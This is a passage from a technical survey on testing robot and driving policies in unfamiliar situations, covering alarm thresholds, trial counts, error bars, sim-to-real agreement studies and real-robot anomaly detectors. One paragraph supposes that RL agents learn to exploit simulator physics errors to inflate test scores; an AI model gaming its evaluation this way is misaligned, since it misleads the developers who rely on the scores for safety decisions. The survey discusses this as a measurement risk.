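They then kept the rehearsal but replaced the candidates with coordinators trained with RL under test conditions. Performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the existing methods fell short mainly because their candidates were too simple, rather than because the rehearsal chose badly among them. For example, a threshold on a single confidence score can't represent a rule such as "ask near ledges".

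This is weaker evidence for the simulated validator than it may seem. If all the candidates perform about equally, even a perfect validator gains little by choosing among them. With a more varied set of candidates, the rehearsal's mistakes might reduce performance more. Danesh and colleagues also left out several environments in which they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice, and observed that the rehearsal predicted poorly in many of these. The result therefore applies to environments where someone has already imitated the test conditions reasonably well.

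They also found that methods chosen through the rehearsal had the best score in 14 of the 19 environments, ahead of fixed rules such as always asking for help. But 13 of the 16 methods compared used the rehearsal, so one of them would have had the best score in about 15 environments by chance.

### Where to set the alarm

A detector that only raises alarms has no task reward to guide the choice of threshold, so developers usually base the threshold on the detector's scores on normal episodes, commonly by taking a high percentile. Maguire and colleagues set their thresholds by hand, but they also show how a percentile would work at one location. They fitted a smooth probability curve to the image errors from normal driving there and found that 99.5% of the curve lies below 35.65, close to their chosen threshold of 35.

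With a 99.5% limit, one normal image in 200 still exceeds the threshold, or one every ten seconds at 20 images a second. The alarm depends on three predicted errors, so false alarms could be more or less frequent than this. On the same curve, a threshold that normal images exceeded only once an hour would be about 50. This would delay the alarm, and some alarms already came too late with the lower thresholds. The estimate of 50 is also uncertain because it depends on the extreme end of the curve, where there are few data to check the fit.

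The strictest common rule sets the threshold at the highest score from normal data that the detector did not train on. Mittag and colleagues used a high percentile for most of their detectors but used the maximum for PEDM, and this is the main reason PEDM's alarms came so late. Collecting more normal data can raise a threshold set at the maximum but cannot lower it.

A compromise is to count false alarms by episode. Record the highest score in each of n normal episodes and use the k-th highest of these as the threshold. If the next normal episode is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so

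probability of a false alarm in the next normal episode = k / (n + 1)

With 199 normal drives and the tenth-highest value, this is 10/200, or 5%. The formula still holds when false alarms come in bursts, because a burst within one drive counts only once. It fails if the next drive isn't like the calibration drives, for example because those all took place in summer and it is now November.

A threshold set by hand can use knowledge that no formula contains, but other people can't easily check it. Maguire and colleagues legitimately derived their thresholds from normal driving, but each applied to only one location, so a car on an unfamiliar street would have no threshold. Developers who set a value by hand should record it before they run the agent in any novel situation.

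### How many scenarios are enough?

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails in a fraction p of scenarios, it passes n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine successes in nine scenarios, p is about 28%, meaning that an agent with a 28% failure rate would still pass all nine about once in 20 attempts. For 300 successes in 300 scenarios, p is about 1%.

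When the score isn't perfect, developers need a two-sided confidence interval. The usual plus-or-minus formula fails near 0 and 100%, where it can give an interval of zero width. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson interval or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval in those cases. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the 95% Wilson interval for every possible result in ten trials. Five successes are compatible with true rates between 24% and 76%, and ten successes with rates between 72% and 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, therefore treats its scores from ten episodes per task as rough indications and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task.

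Comparing two methods takes more trials than measuring one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per method. Running both methods in the same scenarios from the same starting states, which is easy in a simulator, reduces this number because the scenario's difficulty then affects both equally. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, estimates that 57 matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points if the two methods get different results in 30% of the pairs.

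Developers can also save trials by stopping early, but this needs a test designed for it. Checking an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping when the result looks good produces too many false discoveries. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential procedure that allows early stopping and works with graded scores as well as pass-or-fail results. In one comparison that Abuelsamen cites, establishing a difference took 18 trials with a graded score and 80 with pass-or-fail results. For emergency responses, speed at impact would be a natural graded score.

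### Why another seed is not another scenario

All these numbers assume independent trials. If a developer runs the vending machine scenario 100 times with different random seeds, the car's exact position and the random choices in its search may vary, but the street, the obstacle and the space around it stay the same. The 100 runs measure how reliably the car handles that scenario and give almost no information about how it would handle a different one.

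Statisticians often express this as an effective number of trials. If N runs are divided equally among scenarios, with m runs in each, and outcomes within a scenario have correlation ρ, then

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The slower test of Maguire and colleagues had 20 runs in each of nine scenarios, or 180 in all. These runs would provide as much information as about 38 independent trials if ρ were 0.2, but only as much as nine if the scenario completely determined the outcome, which would make ρ equal to 1.

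At 30 km/h, the search had 300 runs and an average success rate of 68.8%. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But success rates in the nine scenarios ranged from 25% to 90%, and treating each scenario as one observation gives a margin of about 16 points. Some obstacles also shared a street, and treating each of the five places as one observation widens the margin to about 23 points. Repeating runs makes the result for each scenario more precise, but only adding obstacles and streets could narrow the wider margins much.

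The J-turn test has a similar problem. Its 1,152 conditions include two times of day and three lengths of time for which the run continues after the manoeuvre. Chandra Shekar and colleagues included these variations because they should have no effect, which helps check that the test is working properly. But for estimating how the controller copes with different conditions, the 1,152 trials cover only 192 combinations that are expected to differ.

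Other robot tests have a similar problem. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory keeps running from one job to the next, so a dropped part may spoil several later jobs. The paper concludes that either the whole run must be treated as the independent unit or the analysis must allow for the links between jobs, and it warns that standard corrections for such links can be unreliable with few runs. For claims about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen counts objects instead of attempts. On that basis, a claim accurate to within 10 points needs about 93 objects. Of the 40 surveyed papers that report how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

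Even 300 different scenarios may not justify the 1% figure. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that an interval for average performance assumes the test environments are independent draws from the population of interest. Nobody can draw at random from everything that might block a road. If a program generates the scenarios, the interval applies only to scenarios from that program. If people wrote them, the population is unclear, and the individual results may be more informative than the average.

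### Training runs and error bars

RL training depends partly on chance, so training the same method again can produce a noticeably different policy. Suppose three training runs give policies that succeed in 92%, 88% and 55% of scenarios. A thousand test episodes per policy would measure each rate to within about 3 points, but a fourth run's success rate could easily fall outside the range of the first three. Abuelsamen recommends reporting the results of three runs as a range, since three values are too few for a meaningful confidence interval.

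Many researchers calculate their error bars with a bootstrap. They draw results at random with replacement, recalculate the average, repeat this thousands of times and report how much the average varies. The error bars describe different uncertainties depending on what is drawn. If a test has several runs per scenario, each draw should take a whole scenario with all its runs, or the bootstrap will treat repeated runs of one scenario as separate scenarios. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* resamples test episodes 10,000 times, keeping the two methods' results on each episode together. It notes that the intervals apply only to the training runs that took place.

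The error bars in YRC-Bench also leave out how much the result might change if the novice were retrained. Danesh and colleagues recorded 1,600 episodes at each of six penalty levels for using the expert's time, then calculated the score 1,000 times from random samples of 256 episodes per level. Because these samples are much smaller than the full set, the error bars overstate the uncertainty from the choice of episodes by more than a factor of two.

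### Checking that the score measures the right thing

Simple baselines are an easy way to check whether a precise score is misleading. YRC-Bench includes a coordinator that always asks for help, one that never asks and one that tosses a coin at every step. If a sophisticated method can't beat all three, either the method is poor or the score rewards the wrong behaviour. The equivalent for emergency braking is a car that brakes in every scene, and for detectors it is Mittag and colleagues' null run, which looks for a fault in normal flights.

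An oracle baseline, such as the YRC-Bench coordinators trained under test conditions, indicates how much other methods could improve. Training may not find the best possible coordinator, so the oracle's score only estimates the highest achievable score. Anyone who studies an oracle's behaviour also learns about the test situations, so if the test set is sealed, it is better to train the oracle after the final test.

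The score should also measure something the method didn't optimise. In Abuelsamen's example, a simulated character was meant to copy human movements while handling an object. It could earn the highest imitation reward by never touching the object, because contact disturbed the movement. Likewise, a slower rise in image error shows that Maguire and colleagues' search works, but not that the car is safer. Their collision counts provide the independent evidence about safety.

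### What a report should disclose

Readers can't make any of these checks if papers leave out basic facts. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 reported the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report it.

Mittag and colleagues say a detection experiment should record, among other things, the numbers of normal and faulty episodes, the episode length, when the fault begins, the random seeds, the software versions, the exact trained policy and the method used for confidence intervals. They also want it to record whether each fault acted during the run or was added to a recording later. Abuelsamen asks for raw counts, a success criterion written before the test, and the outcome of each trial.

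For tests of unfamiliar situations, a few more items would make the results much easier to judge:

- the number of distinct scenarios, separately from the number of runs
- how and when the developers chose each threshold, and which data they used
- how many methods and settings they tried, and how often they ran the final test
- which scenarios they left out, and why
- false alarms per hour or per episode of normal operation

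Publishing the code helps, but the code doesn't always match the paper. Abuelsamen compared 63 papers with their published code and found that a setting or formula differed in eight of them. In one, the code set a reward term to zero, while the paper listed it with a positive weight.

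## Do simulated scores predict real-world performance?

A team can keep its test situations sealed, run hundreds of them and calculate sound error bars, and the result may still be wrong about a real machine, because no simulator copies the world exactly. To find out how much this matters, researchers run policies both in simulation and on real machines and compare the scores. The claim that "simulation predicts reality" can then mean any of four things:

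- Simulation puts policies in the right order, so the best one in the simulator is also the best one on the real machine.
- Simulation gives the right success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated runs succeeds in about 80% of real ones.
- Simulation shows which changes do the most damage, for example that an unfamiliar object hurts a policy more than a new background does.
- Simulation predicts whether a policy will behave safely in a situation it has never met.

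Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A developer choosing between two policies only needs a simulator that ranks them correctly, which it can do even if it scores both far too low. But a developer who wants to know whether a car will stop for an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a vending machine, needs a simulator that predicts safe behaviour in novel situations. There is much less evidence that simulators can do this.

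### Measuring agreement

Suppose three policies, A, B and C, succeed on a real robot in 90%, 80% and 30% of runs. The table shows their scores in three invented simulators, along with four measures of how well each simulator's scores agree with the real success rates.

| | A | B | C | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Rank violation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – |
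| Simulator X | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Simulator Y | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Simulator Z | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Linear correlation (Pearson's r) measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

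Rank violation measures how much the ordering mistakes matter. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, then

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator reverses the order of i and j, and 0 otherwise

The overall figure takes the largest violation that involves each policy and averages these over all the policies.

Simulator X has perfect correlations although every score is 30 points too low. A developer using it would choose the right policy but wrongly conclude that policy C never works. Simulator Y's scores are much closer to the real success rates, but it ranks B above A, so a developer who relied on it would choose B and get a success rate 10 points lower. Simulator Z has the same rank correlation as Y, but it swaps B and C, and choosing C over B would lower the success rate by 50 points. Readers therefore can't tell how large the errors are from a paper that reports only a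 correlation.

### A video model as the simulator

Most simulators calculate physics from object shapes, weights and friction that someone has to specify. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video model, trained further on recordings of robots. Given an image from each of the robot's four cameras and the movements the robot is about to make, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy being tested uses these images to choose its next movements, so the test is closed-loop.

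The researchers tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All eight had learned by imitating human-controlled robots, and they operated a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers compared the generated episodes with more than 1,600 real trials in three kinds of test.

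The normal tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with misspelled or translated instructions. People watched each eight-second episode generated by the video model and marked it as a success or a failure. Simulated scores ranked the eight policies accurately and had a strong linear correlation with real scores, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

For the OOD tests, the researchers used an AI image editor to change the view from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo to produce matching views from the other three cameras. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built the same scenes with real objects.

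For the policy that did best in the normal tests, simulation correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance least, the new background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The linear correlation across the changes was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. As in the normal tests, the predicted success rates were too low. Four changes are very few for a correlation, since unrelated scores would reach 0.86 by chance about one time in 14.

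The researchers also compared five of the policies under each change. Simulated and real scores agreed well for backgrounds and toys. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies succeeded so rarely that they were hard to tell apart, but the generated videos helped explain the failures. For example, when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

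The safety tests used edited scenes that contained a hazard. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and the generated video showed its gripper touching a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

These examples show that the method can help search for real hazards, much like a fuzzer. But the study doesn't report how often predicted dangers turned out to be real, or how often a robot that behaved safely in a generated video was dangerous in reality. The second rate matters more for safety, and measuring it would require repeating apparently safe episodes on the real robot too.

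Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the video model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one generated episode, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. In a test of novelty, an error like that could present the policy with a situation the test's designers didn't intend. The eight-second limit also rules out testing whether a robot recovers and finishes a longer job. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report that another video model made stable predictions for more than ten minutes and that its results correlated strongly with real ones, in tasks that include handling rope and sweeping piles of objects.

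### Strong agreement in physics simulators

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested existing robot policies in them without further training. They compared the simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials from RoboArena, in which several groups test the same policies on their own robots. The simulated and real results had a linear correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things such as drawers and cupboards, the correlations were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

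This is good evidence about ranking, particularly because the real scenes were not copies of the simulated ones. It doesn't establish that the simulated success rates are accurate, since the real scores gave partial credit for incomplete attempts. Kim and colleagues also found that the size of a policy's lead can depend on how the instructions are worded. The policy π0.5 beat its predecessor, π0, by 14 percentage points in simulation, but the gap fell to less than one point when the instructions used phrases common in the training data.

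In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned panoramic photographs of real rooms into simulated copies. They compared four kinds of policy, all trained by imitation, on setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. They tested each policy in familiar conditions, in a new scene, with new objects, and with both. They ran each combination 100 times in simulation and 20 times in the real world. The linear correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91.

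That figure comes from success rates averaged over the three tasks, which allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. The results for SmolVLA, one of the four policies, in a new scene with new objects show how much this can hide:

| Task | Simulated success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set out tableware | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Open microwave | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Fold cloth | 0.38 | 0.05 |
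| Average | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The average simulated score was off by only four points, but the scores for individual tasks were off by 15, 31 and 33 points. Across all 48 combinations of policy, task and condition, the average error was about 17 points. Simulation overestimated the success rate for cloth in all 16 cases.

The error also grew with novelty, averaging about 10 points in familiar conditions, 17 in new scenes and 20 with new objects. Chance explains part of each figure, since there were only 20 real runs per combination, but it probably doesn't explain why the error doubled.

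The simulated and real policies were also trained differently. According to Lu and colleagues, the simulated policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task and the real ones from 50 collected on the real robot. The 0.91 therefore shows that a training method that works well in simulation tends to work well in reality. It is weaker evidence that testing a trained policy in simulation predicts how that same policy will behave on a real robot.

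### Weak agreement, and why results differ

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, found much weaker agreement. Their toolkit, PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, uses an AI model to estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed. They applied it to recordings from RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, and compared the simulated and real rankings of nine policies. The rank correlation ranged from 0.18 for the furthest point each robot reached in a task to 0.58 for success rates.

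Both rankings put π0.5 first. Without it, the rank correlation falls to about 0.40 for success rates and to −0.17 for furthest progress. Simulation identified the one outstanding policy but predicted the order of the others poorly.

Several differences between the studies, most basically the choice of tasks, help explain why one correlation is 0.96 and another 0.18. Kim and colleagues calculated their strongest correlation for a single skill, picking up objects. The RoboDojo rankings cover many kinds of task, and only six tasks appear in both the simulated and real halves of the benchmark. Some of the disagreement between its simulated and real rankings may therefore come from policies being good at one set of tasks and bad at the other, which would happen even with a perfect simulator.

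The gap between simulated and real performance also depends on the physical contact a task involves. In the six shared tasks, robots made more progress on average in reality than in simulation when filling a pen holder, which tolerates small errors. They did much worse in reality at sorting objects, hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. A slight error in friction or alignment can determine whether a tube goes in, and cloth is difficult to simulate for similar reasons.

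The range of policies also affects the correlation. π0.5 succeeded in 17% of real RoboDojo runs, but the other eight each succeeded in less than 5%. Judging by the percentages, most policies had about 170 real runs, so only five successes separate second place from joint sixth, and chance alone could change their order.

Simulated scores can correlate poorly with real ones because the real scores barely vary. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports an experiment in which a policy trained by imitation put objects into a box. From three easy starting positions, the policy scored 0.98 out of 1 on the real robot, which left almost no variation to predict, and the correlation between simulated and real results in individual scenes was about −0.05. Adding a harder starting position lowered the real average to about 0.83 and raised the correlation to 0.59,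 with the same simulator and robot.

Finally, the studies differ in how novel their test conditions were. Picking up everyday objects in an unfamiliar kitchen is only mildly novel for a policy trained in many rooms. The errors in *WorldComposer* suggest that a correlation measured in such conditions may not hold in more novel ones.

### Which changes do the most damage?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested whether the changes that hurt performance most in simulation also hurt it most on a real robot. The study ran five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot. It changed the image (blur, contrast or lighting), the layout of the scene, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. It included 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, with five real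 runs for each combination of model, task and kind of change.

If S_d is a policy's success rate under change d, its sensitivity to that change is

sensitivity = (highest S − S_d) / (highest S − lowest S)

where the highest and lowest are taken over all the kinds of change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs with altered images, 70% with reworded instructions, 50% with a new layout and 30% with new objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The measure ignores the overall level of success, so a policy whose success rates varied only between 80% and 78% would also have a sensitivity of 1 to the worst change.

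The table shows sensitivities averaged over the five policies. The last column shows how well each simulator ranked the policies, averaged over the kinds of change it supports.

| Environment | Image | Instruction | Layout | New object | Average rank correlation with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | – |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
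| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested | 0.40 |

Only REALM ranked the four changes in the same order as the real-robot tests. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have concluded that new layouts were the main problem and new objects a minor one, and might have collected the wrong training data. The average rank correlations also hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the instruction changed, but had no correlation with it when the image changed. With only five policies, a swap or two in the ranking can change these correlations considerably.

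In the study, giving the policies a small amount of extra training in REALM raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and reduced the average error in the sensitivities from 0.11 to 0.04. The likely reason is that a policy can fail in a simulator just because the images look unlike those from a real camera, and some training on simulated images removes that problem.

This remedy is poorly suited to testing novelty because the extra training data came from the same conditions as the test. It would be safer to train the policies on ordinary simulated scenes, without the unfamiliar objects and layouts. According to the study, too much extra training can also make policies repeat fixed movements, which hides how well they generalize.

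### What remains unknown about RL agents and emergencies

Nearly all these results come from robot arms whose policies learned largely by imitation. In one of the few exceptions, a small navigation test by Lu and colleagues, a wheeled robot found its target in 12 of 20 simulated runs and 10 of 20 real ones. None of the comparisons involves a car.

These studies hardly address the risk that RL agents will learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Trial and error reinforces whatever works in the simulator, including actions that work only because the physics is slightly wrong. If the agent is then tested in the same simulator, those actions will inflate its score. Further training could raise the simulated score while making the agent worse on a real machine. The π policies that Kim and colleagues tested had learned mainly from real robots, so they had little opportunity to exploit errors in the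 simulator. The high correlation between their simulated and real scores may not hold for an agent trained for millions of steps in the simulator.

A simulator can predict a policy's overall success rate accurately but still be wrong about emergencies, because most episodes are ordinary. If one episode in a hundred contains an emergency, the simulator could predict the wrong outcome in every emergency and still get the overall success rate right to within one percentage point. Simulated and real success rates could also stay highly correlated across policies, since the policies would still differ in how well they handled the other 99 episodes.

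The outcome of an emergency can also depend on a single physical quantity. A car that starts to brake at 30 km/h, 8 metres from a vending machine, stops in time if the simulated tyres allow braking at 7 m/s², as on a dry road. If the real road is wet and allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 8.7 metres and hits the machine at about 8 km/h. A simulator with this error might still rank a driver that brakes early above one that brakes late, but it would predict a safe stop when the real car would crash. Delays in the camera, the computer and the brakes could have the same effect.

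A high correlation on picking tasks is therefore weak evidence that an emergency response will work. Stronger evidence would come from running the same emergencies in simulation and on a real machine, perhaps at low speed with soft obstacles, and comparing the outcomes one by one.

### Correcting simulation with paired trials

When some real trials are possible, they can correct the simulated average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method for this called SureSim. It runs a policy in a large number of simulated scenes, then repeats a random selection of them on a real robot. The estimate of real performance is

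average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose a policy averages 0.80 over 1,000 simulated scenes. When 60 of those scenes, chosen at random, are repeated on the real robot, their simulated scores are on average 0.15 higher than their real ones. The corrected estimate of the policy's real-world average is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

Averaging only the 60 real scores could overestimate performance if those scenes happened to be easy. Suppose their simulated average is 0.84, compared with 0.80 for all 1,000 scenes. Their real average is then 0.69, but the corrected estimate is still 0.65 because the formula subtracts the 0.04 difference between the two simulated averages.

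The paper tested SureSim on policies trained by imitation, using a real robot arm and 60 paired trials at a time. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the experimenters tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Its average score, with partial credit, was 0.174 on up to 700 additional simulated objects. In the paired trials, the simulator underestimated the real scores by 0.058 on average, so the corrected estimate was about 0.23.

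The benefit depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones in individual scenes. If the differences between them vary less than the real scores do, the correction gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone:

| Test | Correlation in paired trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of (real − simulated) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | more than 25% |
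| Box policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | more than 20% |
| Box policy, three easy positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Adding simulations helps only modestly because the size of the correction is estimated from only 60 real trials. In the test with the tomato policy, the confidence interval was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with the additional simulations. Beyond a certain point, more simulation barely narrowed it. This limit is useful because it prevents developers from making a doubtful estimate look as precise as they want just by running the simulator longer.

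SureSim's interval, like any interval for average performance, assumes that the scenes are random draws from the situations of interest. The experiment only approximated this, because its additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, and the experimenters removed any simulated objects that had no real counterpart in category or shape.

The assumption that simulated scores exceed real ones by a constant amount is much harder to satisfy in novel situations. Suppose a driving policy scores 0.15 lower on real dry roads than in simulation, and it scores 0.80 in simulation on ice. Subtracting 0.15 gives a predicted real score of 0.65 on ice, but if the simulator models ice badly, the real score might be 0.30. The dry-road trials would not reveal this error. A valid correction for ice requires real trials on ice, and a valid correction for emergencies requires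 trials in real emergencies. Developers use simulation to avoid such trials.

### Simulation as safety evidence for vehicles

Vehicle regulators have also required manufacturers to compare simulation with physical tests. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, allowed manufacturers to use simulation to help verify their safety concept, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. They had to show what the simulation tool covered, that it was valid for the scenario, and how its results correlated with physical tests.

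The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, required a wider assessment of the credibility of simulation tools. It covered what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, whether their users are suitably trained, and whether the tools suit the conditions the vehicle is designed for. Because the UN rule requires validity in the scenario concerned, a simulator that reproduces ordinary lane keeping would need separate evidence before its results could be used to judge how a vehicle responds to a vending machine in the lane.

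## Do alarms and recoveries developed in simulation work on real robots?

The real world is out-of-distribution for a detector that learned what is normal in a simulator. Real cameras add noise and blur, and the friction in real joints differs slightly from the simulated friction. The detector may give constant false alarms, and if engineers raise its threshold to reduce them, it may miss real dangers.

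A new threshold can correct for a constant difference between simulated and real scores, but it may not correct for one that varies. Suppose a detector gives normal simulated images scores between 5 and 10 and gives an obstacle 14, so a threshold of 12 separates them. If every real image scores 5 points higher, normal images score 10 to 15 and the obstacle scores 19, so a threshold of 17 works just as well. But if real images score anywhere from 0 to 10 points higher, depending on the light, normal images can score as high as 20 and the obstacle as low as 14, so no threshold can separate them.

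Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, measured how much accuracy a failure detector can lose when it moves from simulation to real robots. They trained a vision-language model to judge from images whether a robot arm had done what an instruction asked. The failures were recordings paired with the wrong instruction, such as one naming a different block. After training only on simulated recordings, the model judged 88% to 91% of simulated cases correctly, depending on the number of cameras, but only 56% to 62% of real ones, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model not trained on this task, judged 69% to 75% of the real cases correctly. When the researchers retrained the last part of their detector on real recordings, its accuracy rose to between 71% and 74%. Accuracy was lower when they mixed simulated recordings into that retraining. The paper is inconsistent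 about whether a "positive" is a success or a failure, so it is unclear whether most of the errors were false alarms or missed failures.

### Body sensors and new thresholds

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a detector that uses no images. The detector monitors a Unitree G1 humanoid robot 50 times a second through its joint and body sensors. The robot walks, throws and performs two dances using policies trained with RL. The detector learned from simulated runs in which nothing went wrong.

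For each sensor reading o, RAPT's network uses the recent history to output an expected value μ and a spread σ. Leaving out a constant, the reading's score is

score = ½ [log σ² + (o − μ)² / σ²]

An error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score of a reading that normally varies by 0.1, but 12.5 to the score of one that normally varies by 0.02. RAPT raises an alarm if any single reading's score, or the average over all readings, goes well above its highest value in normal calibration runs. Checking each reading matters because a fault in one joint can disappear in an average over the whole body. The researchers also tested adding a simpler check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range.

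In simulation, Munn and colleagues introduced 15 kinds of fault and allowed false alarms in at most 0.5% of normal episodes. At that limit, RAPT detected 72% of faults during throwing, 74% during walking, and 67% and 75% during the two dances. The strongest competing method detected between 30% and 44%.

For the real robot, the researchers kept the network and reset only the thresholds, using three normal one-minute runs. They then ran 63 trials with an anomaly, such as a push, a collision, an added load or a failed motor, and 15 normal trials of up to ten minutes. RAPT with the range check caught 56 of the 63 anomalies (89%) and raised one false alarm, during a ten-minute run. Deep SVDD, which had performed poorly in CoinRun, caught 18 anomalies and raised false alarms in 9 of the 15 normal trials.

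The faults on the robot were different from those in simulation and the false-alarm limit no longer applied, so the higher detection rate on the robot doesn't show that RAPT works better there. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. Confirming the 0.5% limit would take roughly 600 normal runs without a false alarm.

Resetting the thresholds also changes what counts as an anomaly. When the thresholds come from simulation, any persistent difference between the simulated and real robot can trigger an alarm. This is useful for debugging, and it helped the researchers find badly tuned wrist motors. Once the thresholds are reset with data from the real robot, those differences count as normal behaviour. For example, if a knee motor was already weak during the three minutes of calibration, RAPT may not flag the weakness later.

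### A camera alarm on a real arm

The closest camera-based equivalent did much worse. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that carry out several skills in a row. If one skill leaves a drawer open, the next may stall because the arm learned it with the drawer closed. The paper's monitor estimates progress through the current skill from camera images and raises an alarm if the estimate stops rising. Its AUROC was 0.903 in simulation, but on a real arm it was 0.625 with familiar objects and 0.672 with unfamiliar ones. Over 45 trials, the monitor caught half of the failures and raised false alarms in 26% of successes, a result that Wagh and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

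They attribute this mainly to the camera's position. In an external camera's view, a failed grasp can look just like a successful one, because the arm still makes the same placing movement with an empty gripper. New thresholds can't fix that, but a camera on the wrist or a sensor in the gripper might. It is also not entirely clear what was transferred from simulation, because they describe the monitor as unchanged but also mention that part of it had been trained on recordings of the same real objects.

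The recovery method also differed between simulation and the real arm. In simulation, a learned controller closed the drawer before the arm tried again, and the system raised the success rate for completing three skills in a row from 7.6% to 26.5%. On the real arm, a different policy tried to restore the scene in response to a written instruction. It rescued 3 of 21 failed attempts, while none of 19 were rescued without it. If the policy had no effect, all three rescues would still fall in the group that used it about 13% of the time.

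### Pause, move, start again

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, avoided the problem of an unfamiliar real world by building their detector from real images. It compares each picture from a camera on the robot's wrist with stored pictures from normal runs, and raises an alarm if even the most similar one is too different. The robot then tries up to three responses, and moves on to the next only if the anomaly persists:

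1. It pauses for four or five seconds.
2. It moves its arm by about two centimetres.
3. It returns to a starting position of a kind that has led to success before, and begins the task again.

They tested this on two robot arms. The first had to reach a door handle, using an RL policy trained in simulation on camera images and joint positions. The second had to put a toy apple in a bowl, using Octo, a general-purpose policy trained by imitation on existing robot data rather than in simulation. During the runs, they blocked the camera or the target, and in the second task they also removed the bowl, shook it or turned it upside down.

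| | Door handle | Apple in bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 64% of 25 runs | 56% of 25 runs |
| Anomalies, no detector or recovery | 0% of 20 runs | 48% of 25 runs |
| Anomalies, with detector and recovery | 75% of 20 runs | 60% of 25 runs |

The improvement at the door is too large to be chance, but the improvement with the bowl is only three more successes, from 12 to 15. The door-handle policy's 64% success rate in normal conditions also depended on training with randomly changed colours. A version trained without them succeeded in 4% of runs, so the move from simulated to real images was enough to make it fail almost every time, even without an anomaly.

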